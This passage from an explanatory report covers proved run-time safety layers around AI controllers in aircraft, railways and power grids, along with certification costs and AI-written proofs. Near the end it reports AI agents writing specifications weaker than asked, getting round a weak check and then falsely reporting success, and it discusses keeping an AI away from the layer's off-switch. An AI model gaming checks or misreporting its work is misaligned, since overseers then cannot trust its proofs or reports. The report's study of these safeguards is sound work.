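The question is more pressing for the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters, because nobody is on board to switch off the AI. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force's open autonomy architecture separates the software that plans the mission from the software that keeps the aircraft flying, and a filter would fit naturally between the two. But separation alone does not stop the mission software from commanding a dangerous manoeuvre, and the Air Force has published little about what would block such a command.

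*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) describes a smaller-scale demonstration of a run-time assurance layer around a neural network that steers an aircraft while taxiing. Several monitors checked for danger, and the team used formal methods to generate some of the critical components. The layer kept the system safe despite failures and unexpected inputs. This is closer than Auto GCAS or Guardrails to the case that interests defence buyers, because the layer supervised AI and part of it was proved, but taxiing is much slower and simpler than combat.

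### Proved software on the railways

Railways have used proved protective software the longest. It suits trains because, like the car approaching the wall, they move along a line and have to stop before the next obstacle.

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, in which engineers first state mathematically what must always be true, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They then turn this statement into a program in small steps, proving at each step that the new version still satisfies the earlier one. Abrial, who invented the method, reported in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) that the work involved 27,800 proofs and produced 86,000 lines of code. Software completed about 92% of the proofs automatically, and people needed seven person-months for the rest, not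 counting the work of writing the mathematical model.

Behm and colleagues (1999) reported in *Météor* that neither testing nor the first months of service revealed a fault in the proved software. The designers also guarded against some of the ways a computer can fail to run a program correctly. The processor attached a check code to each piece of data, so that a hardware error would produce a mismatch and stop the train.

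The proof covered only the program, but engineers later tried to cover the whole railway too. Sabatier and colleagues (2012) set out a system-level proof for new signalling on New York's Flushing line, addressing collisions and excessive speed. Such a proof requires engineers to write down their assumptions about brakes, track and sensors.

Those assumptions can also fail on a railway. In February 2014, a train on Tokyo's Toyoko line ran into another at Motosumiyoshi station during heavy snow. It had automatic train control and was braking, but the snow had weakened its brakes too much for it to stop in the available distance. Nobody had proved that system in the way described above, but a proof that assumed normal braking would not have prevented the collision.

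In Paris and New York, the protective software supervises conventional automatic controls or a human driver. These projects show that a team can prove protective software for a public transport system and run it for years. They provide no evidence about how often a learned controller would rely on such a layer or what new hazards it would bring.

### Nuclear plants, flood barriers and power grids

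Formal methods have a similar history in other infrastructure. The Canadian regulator decided that testing was not enough for the computerised shutdown systems at Ontario Hydro's new Darlington nuclear station. It made Ontario Hydro check the code against mathematical tables of the required behaviour before the first reactor could start up around 1990. The software was conventional, as it was at Britain's Sizewell B.

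The Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam, which opened in 1997, has two enormous gates. A computer closes them automatically, using no AI. Tretmans, Wijbrans and Chaudron (2001) describe how the system's developers wrote formal specifications and used a program called a model checker to search the design for communication errors. The developers did not prove the complete code correct. December 2023 was the first time the computer closed the barrier because the forecast water level in a storm had reached the normal threshold.

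In 2018, Gamble and Gao described neural networks that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres, with protective layers around them. Every five minutes the AI chose settings to save energy. It discarded any action that broke limits written by the operators, and the local control system checked the chosen action again before carrying it out. If the AI behaved unexpectedly, the plant could return to its ordinary rules, and an operator could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of around 30%.

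This arrangement has most of the parts of a run-time assurance system: an AI as primary controller, two checks and a conventional backup. Gamble and Gao did not prove that the backup could always keep the plant within limits after an approved action. The risk is smaller than on an aircraft, because a large cooling system changes over minutes and operators have time to correct a mistake.

In early 2022, Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller operate valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. This shows that a learned controller can run a real industrial process for weeks, but the companies reported operating results and no stability proof. By the calculation used for Auto GCAS, 35 days without a dangerous failure would support a claim of no more than one such failure in about 12 days, so keeping the risk low still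 depended mostly on the plant's conventional safety systems.

The learned grid controllers described earlier have proofs, but their published tests were done in simulation. Electricity, water and nuclear companies seldom publish details of their control software, partly for security reasons. One of them could be running a proved layer around an AI controller without outsiders knowing, in which case others deciding whether to install one couldn't learn from its successes and failures.

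## What makes it technically hard to add a layer to a system already in service?

Engineers who add a layer to a machine in service have to work with the sensors, computers and documents it already has. They need an accurate model of the machine, access to its measurements and commands, and enough computing speed. They also have to find a backup action that suits the machine, and make the layer work alongside its operators and existing protection. The most complete published accounts of this work concern the F-16. Reports from power grids and industry mostly describe failures of conventional protection, but the difficulties are much the same.

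### Finding a model that still fits

Many older plants have no trustworthy model. The manufacturer may have closed, or the drawings may show a pump that the operator replaced ten years ago. Wear also changes a plant, as valves stick and brakes fade.

Even a well-studied system can have a wrong model. On 10 August 1996, a blackout on the western North American grid cut off about 7.5 million customers. When engineers simulated the event with the standard model, the oscillations died out, whereas on the real grid they had grown until the grid broke apart. A stability proof based on that model could have been mathematically correct and still wrong about the grid. North American standards now require the owners of large generators to check their models against measurements, generally every ten years.

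Hobbs and colleagues warn that a detailed model can be exhausting to build and sometimes predicts less accurately than the simple model it replaces. Engineers can instead keep the simple model and prove safety for a range of conditions wide enough to cover its errors. If worn brakes may slow the vehicle approaching the wall at anywhere from 0.8 to 1 m/s², the layer has to use 0.8 in its calculations, and the highest safe speed 50 m from the wall is 8.9 m/s, the same as on the slope.

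An online model check can detect when the plant has drifted outside that range. Two seconds of full braking should take at least 1.6 m/s off the vehicle's speed. If it takes off only 1.4, the brakes are delivering 0.7 m/s², and the layer should lower the limit to 8.4 m/s and alert the operator. But the backup relies on hard braking, and the check gets little data on that if the vehicle seldom brakes hard. Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves that stay open for years. Some operators partly close these valves at intervals to check that they still move.

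Engineers have used a related technique in flight, parameter identification, which estimates an aircraft's characteristics from flight data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes X-62A flights with a "bolt-on" control system that uses it. This is a company announcement about adapting a controller, so it provides little evidence about keeping a proof valid. If a layer took its model from such a system, the proof would have to cover every estimate the system might supply, including wrong ones.

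### Reaching the measurements and commands

A filter has to read the system's state, and every command must pass through it on the way to the actuators. Both are easy on the X-62A, which the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* calls a sandbox for development testing. For the Guardrails trial, a Lockheed Martin module passed the aircraft's state to the filter and turned the filter's output into lower-level commands. Singletary and colleagues explain that the pilot commanded a pitch rate but the filter worked in g, so software converted the command to g before filtering and back to a pitch rate afterwards. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, a later campaign added another supplier's autonomy software, safety constraints and extra hardware within three months.

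Auto GCAS needed new hardware on some F-16s but only new software on others. On those with digital flight computers, it was "purely a software update", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Earlier F-16s have analog computers, which had no software to modify. *Collision avoidance technology expands to F-16 aircraft* (Woodard, 2013) describes a hybrid computer that the Air Force Research Laboratory developed for them by fitting digital cards into the analog unit.

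Old industrial controllers often use protocols such as Modbus, which has no built-in way to check who sent a message. A controller may therefore act on commands from any computer on its network. An engineer can easily connect a filter to such a network, but the AI, an operator's workstation or an intruder could send commands around it. The engineer has to block those routes, for example with separate wiring or a device that discards commands from any source except the filter.

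If the layer can't be inserted between a sealed controller and its actuators, it can adjust the controller's target instead. Hobbs and colleagues call this a reference governor. Suppose an old controller overshoots every change of pressure by 20%, and the vessel's limit is 105 bar. A step from 70 to 100 bar would peak at 106 bar. The governor could raise the target to 85 first, let the pressure settle, and then raise it to 100, so that the pressure peaks at 103. The sealed controller now counts as part of the plant, so the proof needs a model of the controller's behaviour too.

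### Slow computers and late commands

An early automatic ground-avoidance system worked on an experimental F-16 in the 1980s, but according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, data storage was not advanced enough to put it on operational aircraft. Designers still have to allow for old computers. Hobbs and colleagues note that a collision-avoidance layer for older aircraft may have to use simple responses, such as climbing or turning at a fixed rate.

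A simple monitor needs very little computing. On the pendulum that Nesti and colleagues controlled, it took at most 13 microseconds in total, about a 300th of the control cycle, to read the sensors and the network's command, calculate the Lyapunov function, choose a controller and send the new state to the network. That was on a modern board, however, and a monitor that simulates a whole manoeuvre needs far more computing.

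Sensors, networks and actuators also add delay. Suppose the vehicle takes half a second to respond to the layer, and the AI's last command keeps it accelerating at 1 m/s² during that time. From a speed of v m/s, it covers 0.5v + 0.125 metres during the delay and reaches a speed of v + 0.5 m/s. It then needs (v + 0.5)²/2 metres to stop. The two distances add up to 50 m when v is about 9.0, so the delay lowers the greatest safe speed from 10 to 9.0 m/s. A delay of one second lowers it to 8.1 m/s, and two seconds to 6.4 m/s.

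Engineers can recover some of this loss. If the vehicle coasted during the half second instead of accelerating, the limit would be 9.5 m/s. If the delay comes after the filter and is constant, the layer can use the commands it has already sent to calculate the vehicle's state when the next one takes effect, and base its decision on that instead of assuming the worst. On a shared network the delay varies, so engineers have to find its upper limit and plan for that.

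### When stopping is not safe

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be a manoeuvre, and any manoeuvre has states in which it does not work. The level turn in the Guardrails trial assumed that the aircraft was upright. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow, and has to warn the pilot that recovery is unavailable.

A layer covers more cases if it can choose between several manoeuvres. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has one, whereas a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Hobbs and colleagues say that designers often have the layer wait until only one manoeuvre would still work before it steps in. This interferes least with the pilot, but leaves no alternative if the manoeuvre goes wrong.

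On a power grid, disconnecting protects the equipment but takes supply away from everyone else. In September 2016, storms damaged transmission lines in South Australia and caused a series of voltage dips. Several wind farms had a protective setting, unknown to the grid operator, that limited how many dips their turbines would ride through in a short time. When the turbines reached that limit, nine farms cut their output by a combined 456 megawatts in under seven seconds. The link to the neighbouring state overloaded and disconnected, and almost all of South Australia lost power.

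An AI that controls a battery could have a better backup. The layer could switch the battery to a fixed droop response and disconnect it only if the battery itself is in danger. Engineers would still have to show that the battery has enough charge left for that response.

The backup action also has to end safely. When Britain's grid frequency fell below 49 hertz in August 2019, protective software shut down dozens of trains around London. Drivers could restart some of them, but others had to wait for a technician. Any latched filter carries this risk, because a latch that is reasonable for one machine can disable a whole fleet at once.

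A combat vehicle may have no action that is safe in every situation. Stopping under fire makes it an easier target, and retreating may take it across open ground or expose its thinner rear armour. Engineers can prove that each manoeuvre avoids a ditch or a wall, but they cannot calculate the enemy's response in the same way. A workable compromise is to verify several manoeuvres and let the crew or commander choose the default before a mission, so that a person remains responsible for the tactical choice.

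### False interventions

A layer makes so many decisions that even a tiny error rate can be a nuisance. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so one wrong decision in a million would cause a false intervention about every 28 hours. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. For lift doors, missed dangers matter more than false interventions, because a door that reopens needlessly does little harm.

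The developers of Auto GCAS needed a measurable definition of an unnecessary recovery. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers measured how much time was left at that point before it would be too late to clear the ground. From the results they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that left counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

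The recovery must therefore start in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, and the margins for delay, model error and inaccurate terrain data must all fit into that time. In the 60-degree dive at 250 m/s from the previous section, the aircraft loses about 325 m in 1.5 seconds. If the uncertainties added up to 400 m, no setting could both guarantee a recovery and avoid annoying the pilot, so engineers would have to improve the model, the map or the sensors.

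Auto GCAS has a normal mode with margins that suit most flying. For low-level flight, the pilot can select a second mode with smaller margins, which gives more freedom but less protection. The system also has interlocks that prevent it from starting a recovery in certain conditions, such as during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

Before a layer takes control, engineers can run it in advisory mode, where it receives live data and records what it would have done but sends no commands. Every intervention it records in an ordinary situation is a false alarm that engineers can investigate at no risk. Google introduced its data-centre cooling AI similarly, with operators carrying out the AI's recommendations from 2016 and the AI controlling the cooling directly by 2018. This example supports the method only indirectly, because the AI was not a protective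 layer. Advisory mode can't show how the plant responds when the layer acts, which is why the Auto GCAS teams flew so many real recoveries.

### Who may switch the layer off

F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that having this option made the pilots trust the system more. The guarantee does not hold while the system is off. If the primary controller is an AI, it must have no access to the switch.

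The switch also needs protection from people. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia loaded their own code onto its safety controllers. The controllers had a physical key to prevent remote programming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The intrusion triggered a shutdown, which led to its discovery. A key is therefore a sound precaution only if leaving it in the wrong position sets off an alarm.

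Like Auto GCAS, a layer may also need to disengage itself if its data are unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that each component still sends a regular signal, known as a heartbeat, and that measurements fall within a reasonable range. Disengaging suits an F-16 with an alert pilot. But if an untrusted AI is flying, disengaging leaves control with the AI that the layer was meant to restrain, so engineers should give an uncrewed machine a backup that works without the failed sensor.

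### Conflicts with existing protection

Most machines in service already have limiters, and power equipment has protection relays, which open circuit breakers when a measurement crosses a limit. These devices can interrupt the new layer's backup action if the layer does not account for them. Suppose a filter keeps a generator's voltage below 115% of normal, but an existing relay disconnects the generator after one second above 110%. If the filter held the voltage at 112%, within its safe set, the relay would still disconnect the generator.

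An aircraft can have the same problem with g-limits. In one Guardrails test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees, which requires 3.9 g in a level turn, just within the 4 g limit. At 200 m/s that turn has a radius of about 1.1 km. If an existing limiter allowed only 3 g, the steepest level turn would be at about 70 degrees, with a radius of 1.4 km. A filter designed for the tighter turn would start turning the aircraft some 350 m too late.

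Assume-guarantee contracts can reveal such a mismatch before the aircraft flies. Each component's contract states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Here the filter assumes the aircraft can pull 3.9 g, but the limiter guarantees only 3 g, so the contracts are incompatible. Engineers can check each component against its contract and then check that every assumption matches a guarantee, without analysing the whole aircraft at once.

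A 2014 poster by Barron Associates, a company working for the Air Force Research Laboratory, proposed contracts for each level of an uncrewed aircraft's control system. At one level, the software would guarantee stable attitude as long as the levels below it kept their own contracts. The next level would rely on that guarantee to keep the aircraft in safe airspace. The poster left the contract for mission planning to be determined and reported no flight results. Contracts are also hard to write for old equipment because someone has to find out what it really guarantees.

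When several new layers protect one machine, designers can combine them or keep them separate. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that chooses manoeuvres to avoid both other aircraft and the ground, but say that integration greatly increases cost and development time. Separate layers are easier to verify and replace, but they need a rule for resolving conflicts between them. One such design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might cross a geofence to avoid a hillside. That is usually the right choice, but the proof that the aircraft will respect the geofence then has exceptions.

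### Changes that preserve the proof and changes that void it

After installation, engineers need to know which later changes affect the proof.

| Change | Does the filter's proof still hold? | What engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI behind the same filter | Yes | Test performance and how often the filter intervenes |
| New route from the AI to an actuator | No | Block the route or extend the filter to cover it |
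| New stores (weapons, fuel tanks or pods) on an aircraft | Only if the proof allowed for their weight, drag and load limits | Measure the changes and recalculate the safe set |
| New generator on a feeder, a line from a substation to customers | Only if the proof allowed for its output | Update the grid model and check the relays |
| Slower sensor or network | Only if the delay stays within the assumed limit | Measure the longest delay |

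An official quoted by AFRL said the X-62A's safety trips, which are separate from the AI, let the team update AI agents and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports a case in which engineers corrected an agent's code and had it back on the aircraft within hours. But the X-62A also carries safety pilots, so its record doesn't show that a team could safely change the AI on an uncrewed aircraft as fast.

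New stores, by contrast, change the aircraft itself. If Auto GCAS relies on a 5-g pull and a new fuel tank limits the aircraft to 4.5 g, the pull-up in the dive described above would take about 850 m instead of 750 m. An aircraft that started its recovery at the old height could then hit the ground.

A new generator can make an assumption about a grid false. On many feeders, power used to flow only from the substation to the customers, so the voltage fell along the line. A solar plant at the far end raises the voltage there. On an 11,000-volt line with a resistance of 2 ohms, 2 megawatts of solar power raise it by about 360 volts, or 3.3%. A voltage controller whose safety proof left a margin of 3% would no longer be safe.

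Some proofs still hold after such additions. The proof for the learned grid controllers described earlier holds after adding a generator that obeys the same equations, but not after adding an inverter with a significant delay.

The work also depends on how the filter represents the safe set. If engineers calculated the set in advance, they have to recalculate it when the plant changes. If the filter simulates its backup manoeuvre, they may only need to enter new parameters, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but those parameters have to be correct. F-16 pilots already set a switch for light or heavy stores, which changes how hard the flight computer lets them manoeuvre. A filter that relied on this switch would use the wrong model whenever the pilot forgot to change it, unless an online check compared the setting with how the aircraft responded.

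## Which costs, rules and incentives slow adoption?

Before a working layer can go into an aircraft or a power station, somebody has to pay for the change, obtain the supplier's data and persuade an authority to accept the proof in place of other evidence. AI has recently made proofs much faster to write, but writing the proof is only part of the work.

### What it costs to change an approved system

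An approval applies to a particular version of a system. If engineers add a filter, they have to work out which hazards the change could affect, repeat earlier tests to check that nothing else has broken (regression tests), revise the documents and go back to the authority for approval. IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety system. On the North American grid, an owner who changes how a remedial action scheme functions has to submit it for review again. Much of this work is the same for a small change as for a large one, which discourages engineers from adding a component that may have only a few hundred lines of code.

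The F-35 fighter shows how much a late upgrade can delay deliveries. From July 2023 to July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept aircraft with new computers and software, called Technology Refresh 3, because testing was incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2025 that all 110 F-35s delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. That upgrade was far larger than a filter, but a filter would compete for the same laboratories, test aircraft and approval staff.

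Nuclear operators also normally have to wait for refuelling, which happens every 18 to 24 months, to replace protection equipment. If the work overruns by a day at a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses about $960,000 in sales. Duke Energy applied in 2008 to install digital protection systems without AI at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, received approval in 2010 and installed the first one in 2011.

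A programme manager often pays for the layer out of this year's budget, while the savings from easier updates go to whoever runs the system ten years later. A supplier that charges for every change also has little reason to make changes cheap.

Training engineers is another cost. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) asked 130 experts what limits the use of formal methods in industry. About 70% chose engineers' lack of training, more than any other answer. Companies that have used the methods are more positive. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) surveyed people who had worked on 62 industrial projects. They reported lower costs for 37% of the projects and higher costs for 7%. For the rest, they reported no effect or had no data. People whose projects went badly may have been less willing to reply.

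### Who owns the code and the interface data

The manufacturer may own the information that engineers need to connect a filter to a machine and model the machine's behaviour. Under US defence rules, the government has broad rights to software if it paid for all the development. If the supplier paid, the government normally gets much narrower rights and may be unable to give the code to a competitor. If they shared the cost, the government can usually pass the code to other contractors, but only for government work.

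In a 2023 report on F-35 maintenance, the GAO found that only 55% of the aircraft were fit to fly a mission that March. It listed missing technical data among the reasons the military relied heavily on contractors for repairs. A company that wanted to add a filter would need more sensitive data than a repair shop does, including how the aircraft responds near its limits.

The manufacturer can also reasonably object that if another company's filter overrides its flight-control software and the aircraft crashes, the two companies may spend years arguing over who is liable. The government can negotiate data rights most cheaply while suppliers are still competing for the contract, but for an aircraft that has been in service for 20 years, that competition ended long ago.

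Since 2019, US law has required major new weapon programmes to use a modular design with openly defined interfaces. The GAO reported in January 2025 that 14 of the 20 programmes it reviewed were doing so at least to some extent. An open interface specifies how to send a pitch command, but an engineer designing a filter also needs to know what the aircraft will do next.

### What an authority must accept before a proof counts

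Suppose a supplier has proved a filter's code correct and wants to leave out some of the usual tests. In civil aviation, the supplier would rely on DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C. The supplier first agrees a plan with the authority, and then has to show that:

- the specification uses a notation with an exact mathematical meaning;
- the method is sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it might not;
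- every assumption in the analysis is stated and justified.

If the proof concerns the source code, the supplier must also show that it holds for the compiled machine code. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory, because a proof about the program would not reveal a sensor connected to the wrong input.

Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run. A proof doesn't run any code, so DO-333 instead requires the supplier to show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code does nothing beyond them. A small filter can meet these conditions, but a neural network usually can't, because it has no such set of requirements.

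The authority also has to trust the proof tool. Under another standard, DO-330, the supplier qualifies each tool at one of five levels, with level 1 the most demanding. A program that generates the most critical flight code needs level 1 because it could put an error into the aircraft. A verification tool can only miss an error, so it normally needs level 5, or level 4 if the supplier also uses its results to skip a different check on highly critical software. Each qualification covers one use on one project, although the supplier can reuse much of the evidence.

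*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs, including on the A380. Airbus could spread the cost of tools and training over several aircraft types, but a company with one drone model has to recover such costs from that model alone.

Suppliers may have a cheaper way to establish trust in a tool. Verus, a program that verifies code written in Rust, relies on a large solver called Z3. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how AI agents built small, verified checkers for the solver's answers. An answer counts only if it comes with a certificate that the checkers accept. A supplier could then ask an authority to trust the small checkers instead of the large solver. The supplier would still have to show that the solver was given the right questions, and the project checks only the last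 step of the translation that produces them.

### What ASTM F3269 adds

DO-333 covers the filter's code but not the AI behind it. The main contribution of ASTM F3269, the standard practice on run-time assurance for aircraft, is to address that AI. It divides a system into a complex function (here the AI), a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch, and it also covers input data checks. The monitor, switch and recovery functions need evidence in proportion to the hazard. The developer can then offer less evidence for the complex function, because its failure should no longer be enough to cause an accident.

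The practice requires the developer to show that the monitor detects danger early enough for the recovery to work. The developer can show this through analysis, simulation or tests. A formal proof is not required, though a proved safe set would be strong evidence that the monitor detects danger in time.

ASTM is a private standards body, so the developer still has to persuade an authority to accept the practice as a way to comply with that authority's rules. But the practice gives both sides an agreed structure to start from. Without one, the developer would first have to argue that an aircraft with an unproved network could be acceptable at all.

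### The dispute over speed

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The strategy treats testing, certification and authorities to operate as possible barriers to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. It sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding AI imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions.

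The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires before a major weapon enters full-rate production. The department's own directives and manuals are easier to waive. Even before the strategy, Directive 3000.09 allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon for urgent military need, though not the legal review.

Hegseth had already cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in May 2025, from 94 people to 46, and ended its contractor support. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Congress created the office in 1983 so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only ones judging it. The office also wrote the AI testing manual described earlier. The military services still run the tests, but fewer independent experts now examine them. Developers who submit unfamiliar evidence, such as a stability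 proof, may find it harder to get it reviewed carefully.

There is a serious case for speed. In its 2025 review, the GAO found that major weapon programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. In Ukraine, both sides have revised drones within weeks to counter new jamming. An army that waits for complete evidence has to fight in the meantime with older equipment, which may also get people killed.

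It is less clear that independent testing causes much of the delay. A 2015 GAO report on the test office found few significant disputes with programmes and limited increases in cost and schedule, though it predates the current generation of AI, whose testing may take longer.

Some people outside the military think speed is the wrong priority. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, accepted in July 2025 that verification would be slow and painful. She still considered it necessary for some components if AI agents were to enter military operations or government infrastructure, according to Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025).

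With a proved layer, engineers can change the AI without repeating the proof. Whether this saves money depends on how often the AI changes. Suppose a layer costs $12 million to build and approve, and cuts the cost of reviewing each AI update from $2 million to $500,000. The layer then pays for itself after eight updates, which takes two years if the AI changes every quarter, but 24 years if it changes every three years.

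The calculation assumes that the authority accepts the smaller review. The layer saves nothing if officials insist on the full review or waive it altogether. If they waive it, the developer can justify the layer only by the accidents it might prevent. Frequent waivers therefore weaken the financial case for a layer while leaving fewer other checks in place.

### The Air Force's open autonomy architecture

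The US Air Force has dealt with part of the ownership problem in its collaborative combat aircraft by owning the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the interface standard between the mission software and the aircraft. Its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes semi-autonomous test flights with software from RTX Collins on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44. The Air Force wants to avoid depending on a single vendor, so that it can move a better algorithm onto any aircraft that follows the standard.

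The same interface could let a third company supply a filter. The filter's proof would hold for any vendor's algorithm, which makes a filter more valuable when the Air Force expects to swap algorithms often. However, the announcement presents the architecture as a way to get competition and faster updates, and does not mention a proved component, a run-time monitor or a backup controller.

Even with a common interface, the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 would have different safe sets because they differ in weight, thrust and turning performance. A filter for the YFQ-42 would need a new model and new limits before it could protect a YFQ-44. The Air Force could make this easier by requiring every manufacturer to deliver a verified model of its aircraft along with the interface.

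### AI agents and the Signal proof

Until recently, the labour needed to write a proof was reason enough to avoid formal verification. The proof for seL4 took 20 person-years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified the core encryption code of Signal, whose protocol WhatsApp also uses. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Researchers used AI models to help turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, whose checker tests every step regardless of who wrote it.

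Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* takes the size of the proof from DeepMind's paper. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million connect it to the machine code for Arm processors, so the proof does not rely on the compiler. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

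The checker reads all 6.5 million lines, so people don't have to. But people do have to trust the specifications and the description of how the processor works, which total about 26,000 lines according to Libnanews' *Signal*. At 100 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 260 hours to read them, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took.

DeepMind also tested whether the specifications were strict enough by putting two old bugs, which Signal had already fixed, back into a separate copy of the code. Both times the system proved that the altered code was insecure. A failed attempt to prove the code secure would have been weaker evidence, because the agents might only have missed the right argument. Still, two known bugs are a small sample.

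The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work as described, and it does not cover the whole Signal app. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the agents also benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation, and that DeepMind did not disclose what the project cost. The four-week figure therefore measures elapsed time and can't be compared directly with person-years. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, acknowledged "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

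### How cheap AI-written proofs are

Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, also describes an AI-assisted verification of a safety check in the programming language Move. It took 27 working days, roughly a quarter to a fifth of the five to six months estimated without AI. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved a verified C compiler and its proofs to Lean in six weeks. The agents were translating existing proofs, which is easier than finding new ones.

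The proofs are very long. *SafeJIT* (2026) verified about 6,500 lines of C on two types of processor, using 485,000 lines of Lean, or about 75 lines of proof for each line of code. The ratio was 45 to 1 in the first version and rose as the program gained features that made it faster. A designer who wants a short proof therefore has a reason to keep the filter simple, even when an AI does the proving.

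Running the AI also costs money. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), a study of database software, found that powerful models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the necessary proofs, but that doing so was expensive. The agent that wrote proofs used far more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) than the one that wrote the code. The paper does not settle how to reuse a proof when the design changes, which is the main concern for a system that is updated regularly.

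*Pre-QED* (2026) reduces the work of writing specifications by taking them from existing tests. Many programs come with a harness, a small program that feeds them random inputs to make them crash. The project proves that the harness never fails for any input below 64 megabytes. Its proofs typically run to 600,000 lines and need almost no manual review. But they cover only the calls that the harness makes, and so far the method works only for single-threaded programs on one processor family. An engineer could write a similar harness for a filter to check that each command it sends satisfies the safety inequality.

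### Why specifications still need people

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work moves to deciding what to prove. DeepMind's researchers put most of their effort into specifications, and Tom's Hardware quotes them as concluding that this choice becomes "the hard question".

*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) reports the same experience with software closer to control engineering. Engineers often use semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation, to find Lyapunov functions. Anthropic's Claude wrote almost 18,000 lines to verify a semidefinite programming solver and was good at proving individual statements. But where the instructions were ambiguous, it sometimes wrote weaker specifications than the researchers wanted. They noticed because they knew the code well and reviewed the work in stages.

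A filter's specification could easily be too weak. If it requires only that the filter never send an unsafe command, a filter that never sends any command will pass, and an aircraft fitted with it may crash. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports real examples of this from security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder worked for only one of its possible settings. In another program, a transposed calculation of an encryption key passed every check. An agent also got round a weak check and then reported success.

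An authority has to take seriously the risk that an AI agent will pass off a false proof. A proof checker prevents this as long as the agent can't change the checker, the assumptions or the statement to be proved. A supplier that uses AI to write proofs therefore needs to keep those three under human control.

### PROVERS and Safeguarded AI

Two government programmes are trying to bring these methods into ordinary engineering. DARPA's PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is developing tools for engineers without formal-methods expertise. They are meant to run alongside the usual software tests and help repair proofs after code changes. If they work, they will reduce both the need for specialist training and the cost of each update. Collins Aerospace leads one of the teams, which is applying seL4 and related tools to a mission computer for small air-launched drones.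 Collins also supplies mission software for the YFQ-42, but the Air Force has not announced any plan to use the PROVERS work on that aircraft.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann revised that plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training its own models to tools for modelling and proof. It also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

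The programme now starts with cybersecurity, in the hope of moving on to physical systems such as energy and transport. One possible application is a main controller with a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a proof for the whole combination. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves limited time to extend the work from software to machinery.

Ammann observes that the value of a proof depends on who is willing to act on it. A regulator, for example, needs to know that the proof applies to the exact version of the system under review. ARIA is also interested in certificates that an outsider can check without seeing confidential information. These could help when a manufacturer will not release its aircraft model, or when the model is classified. The regulator would still need a reason to believe that the hidden model matches the aircraft.

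### Which costs cheaper proofs would lower

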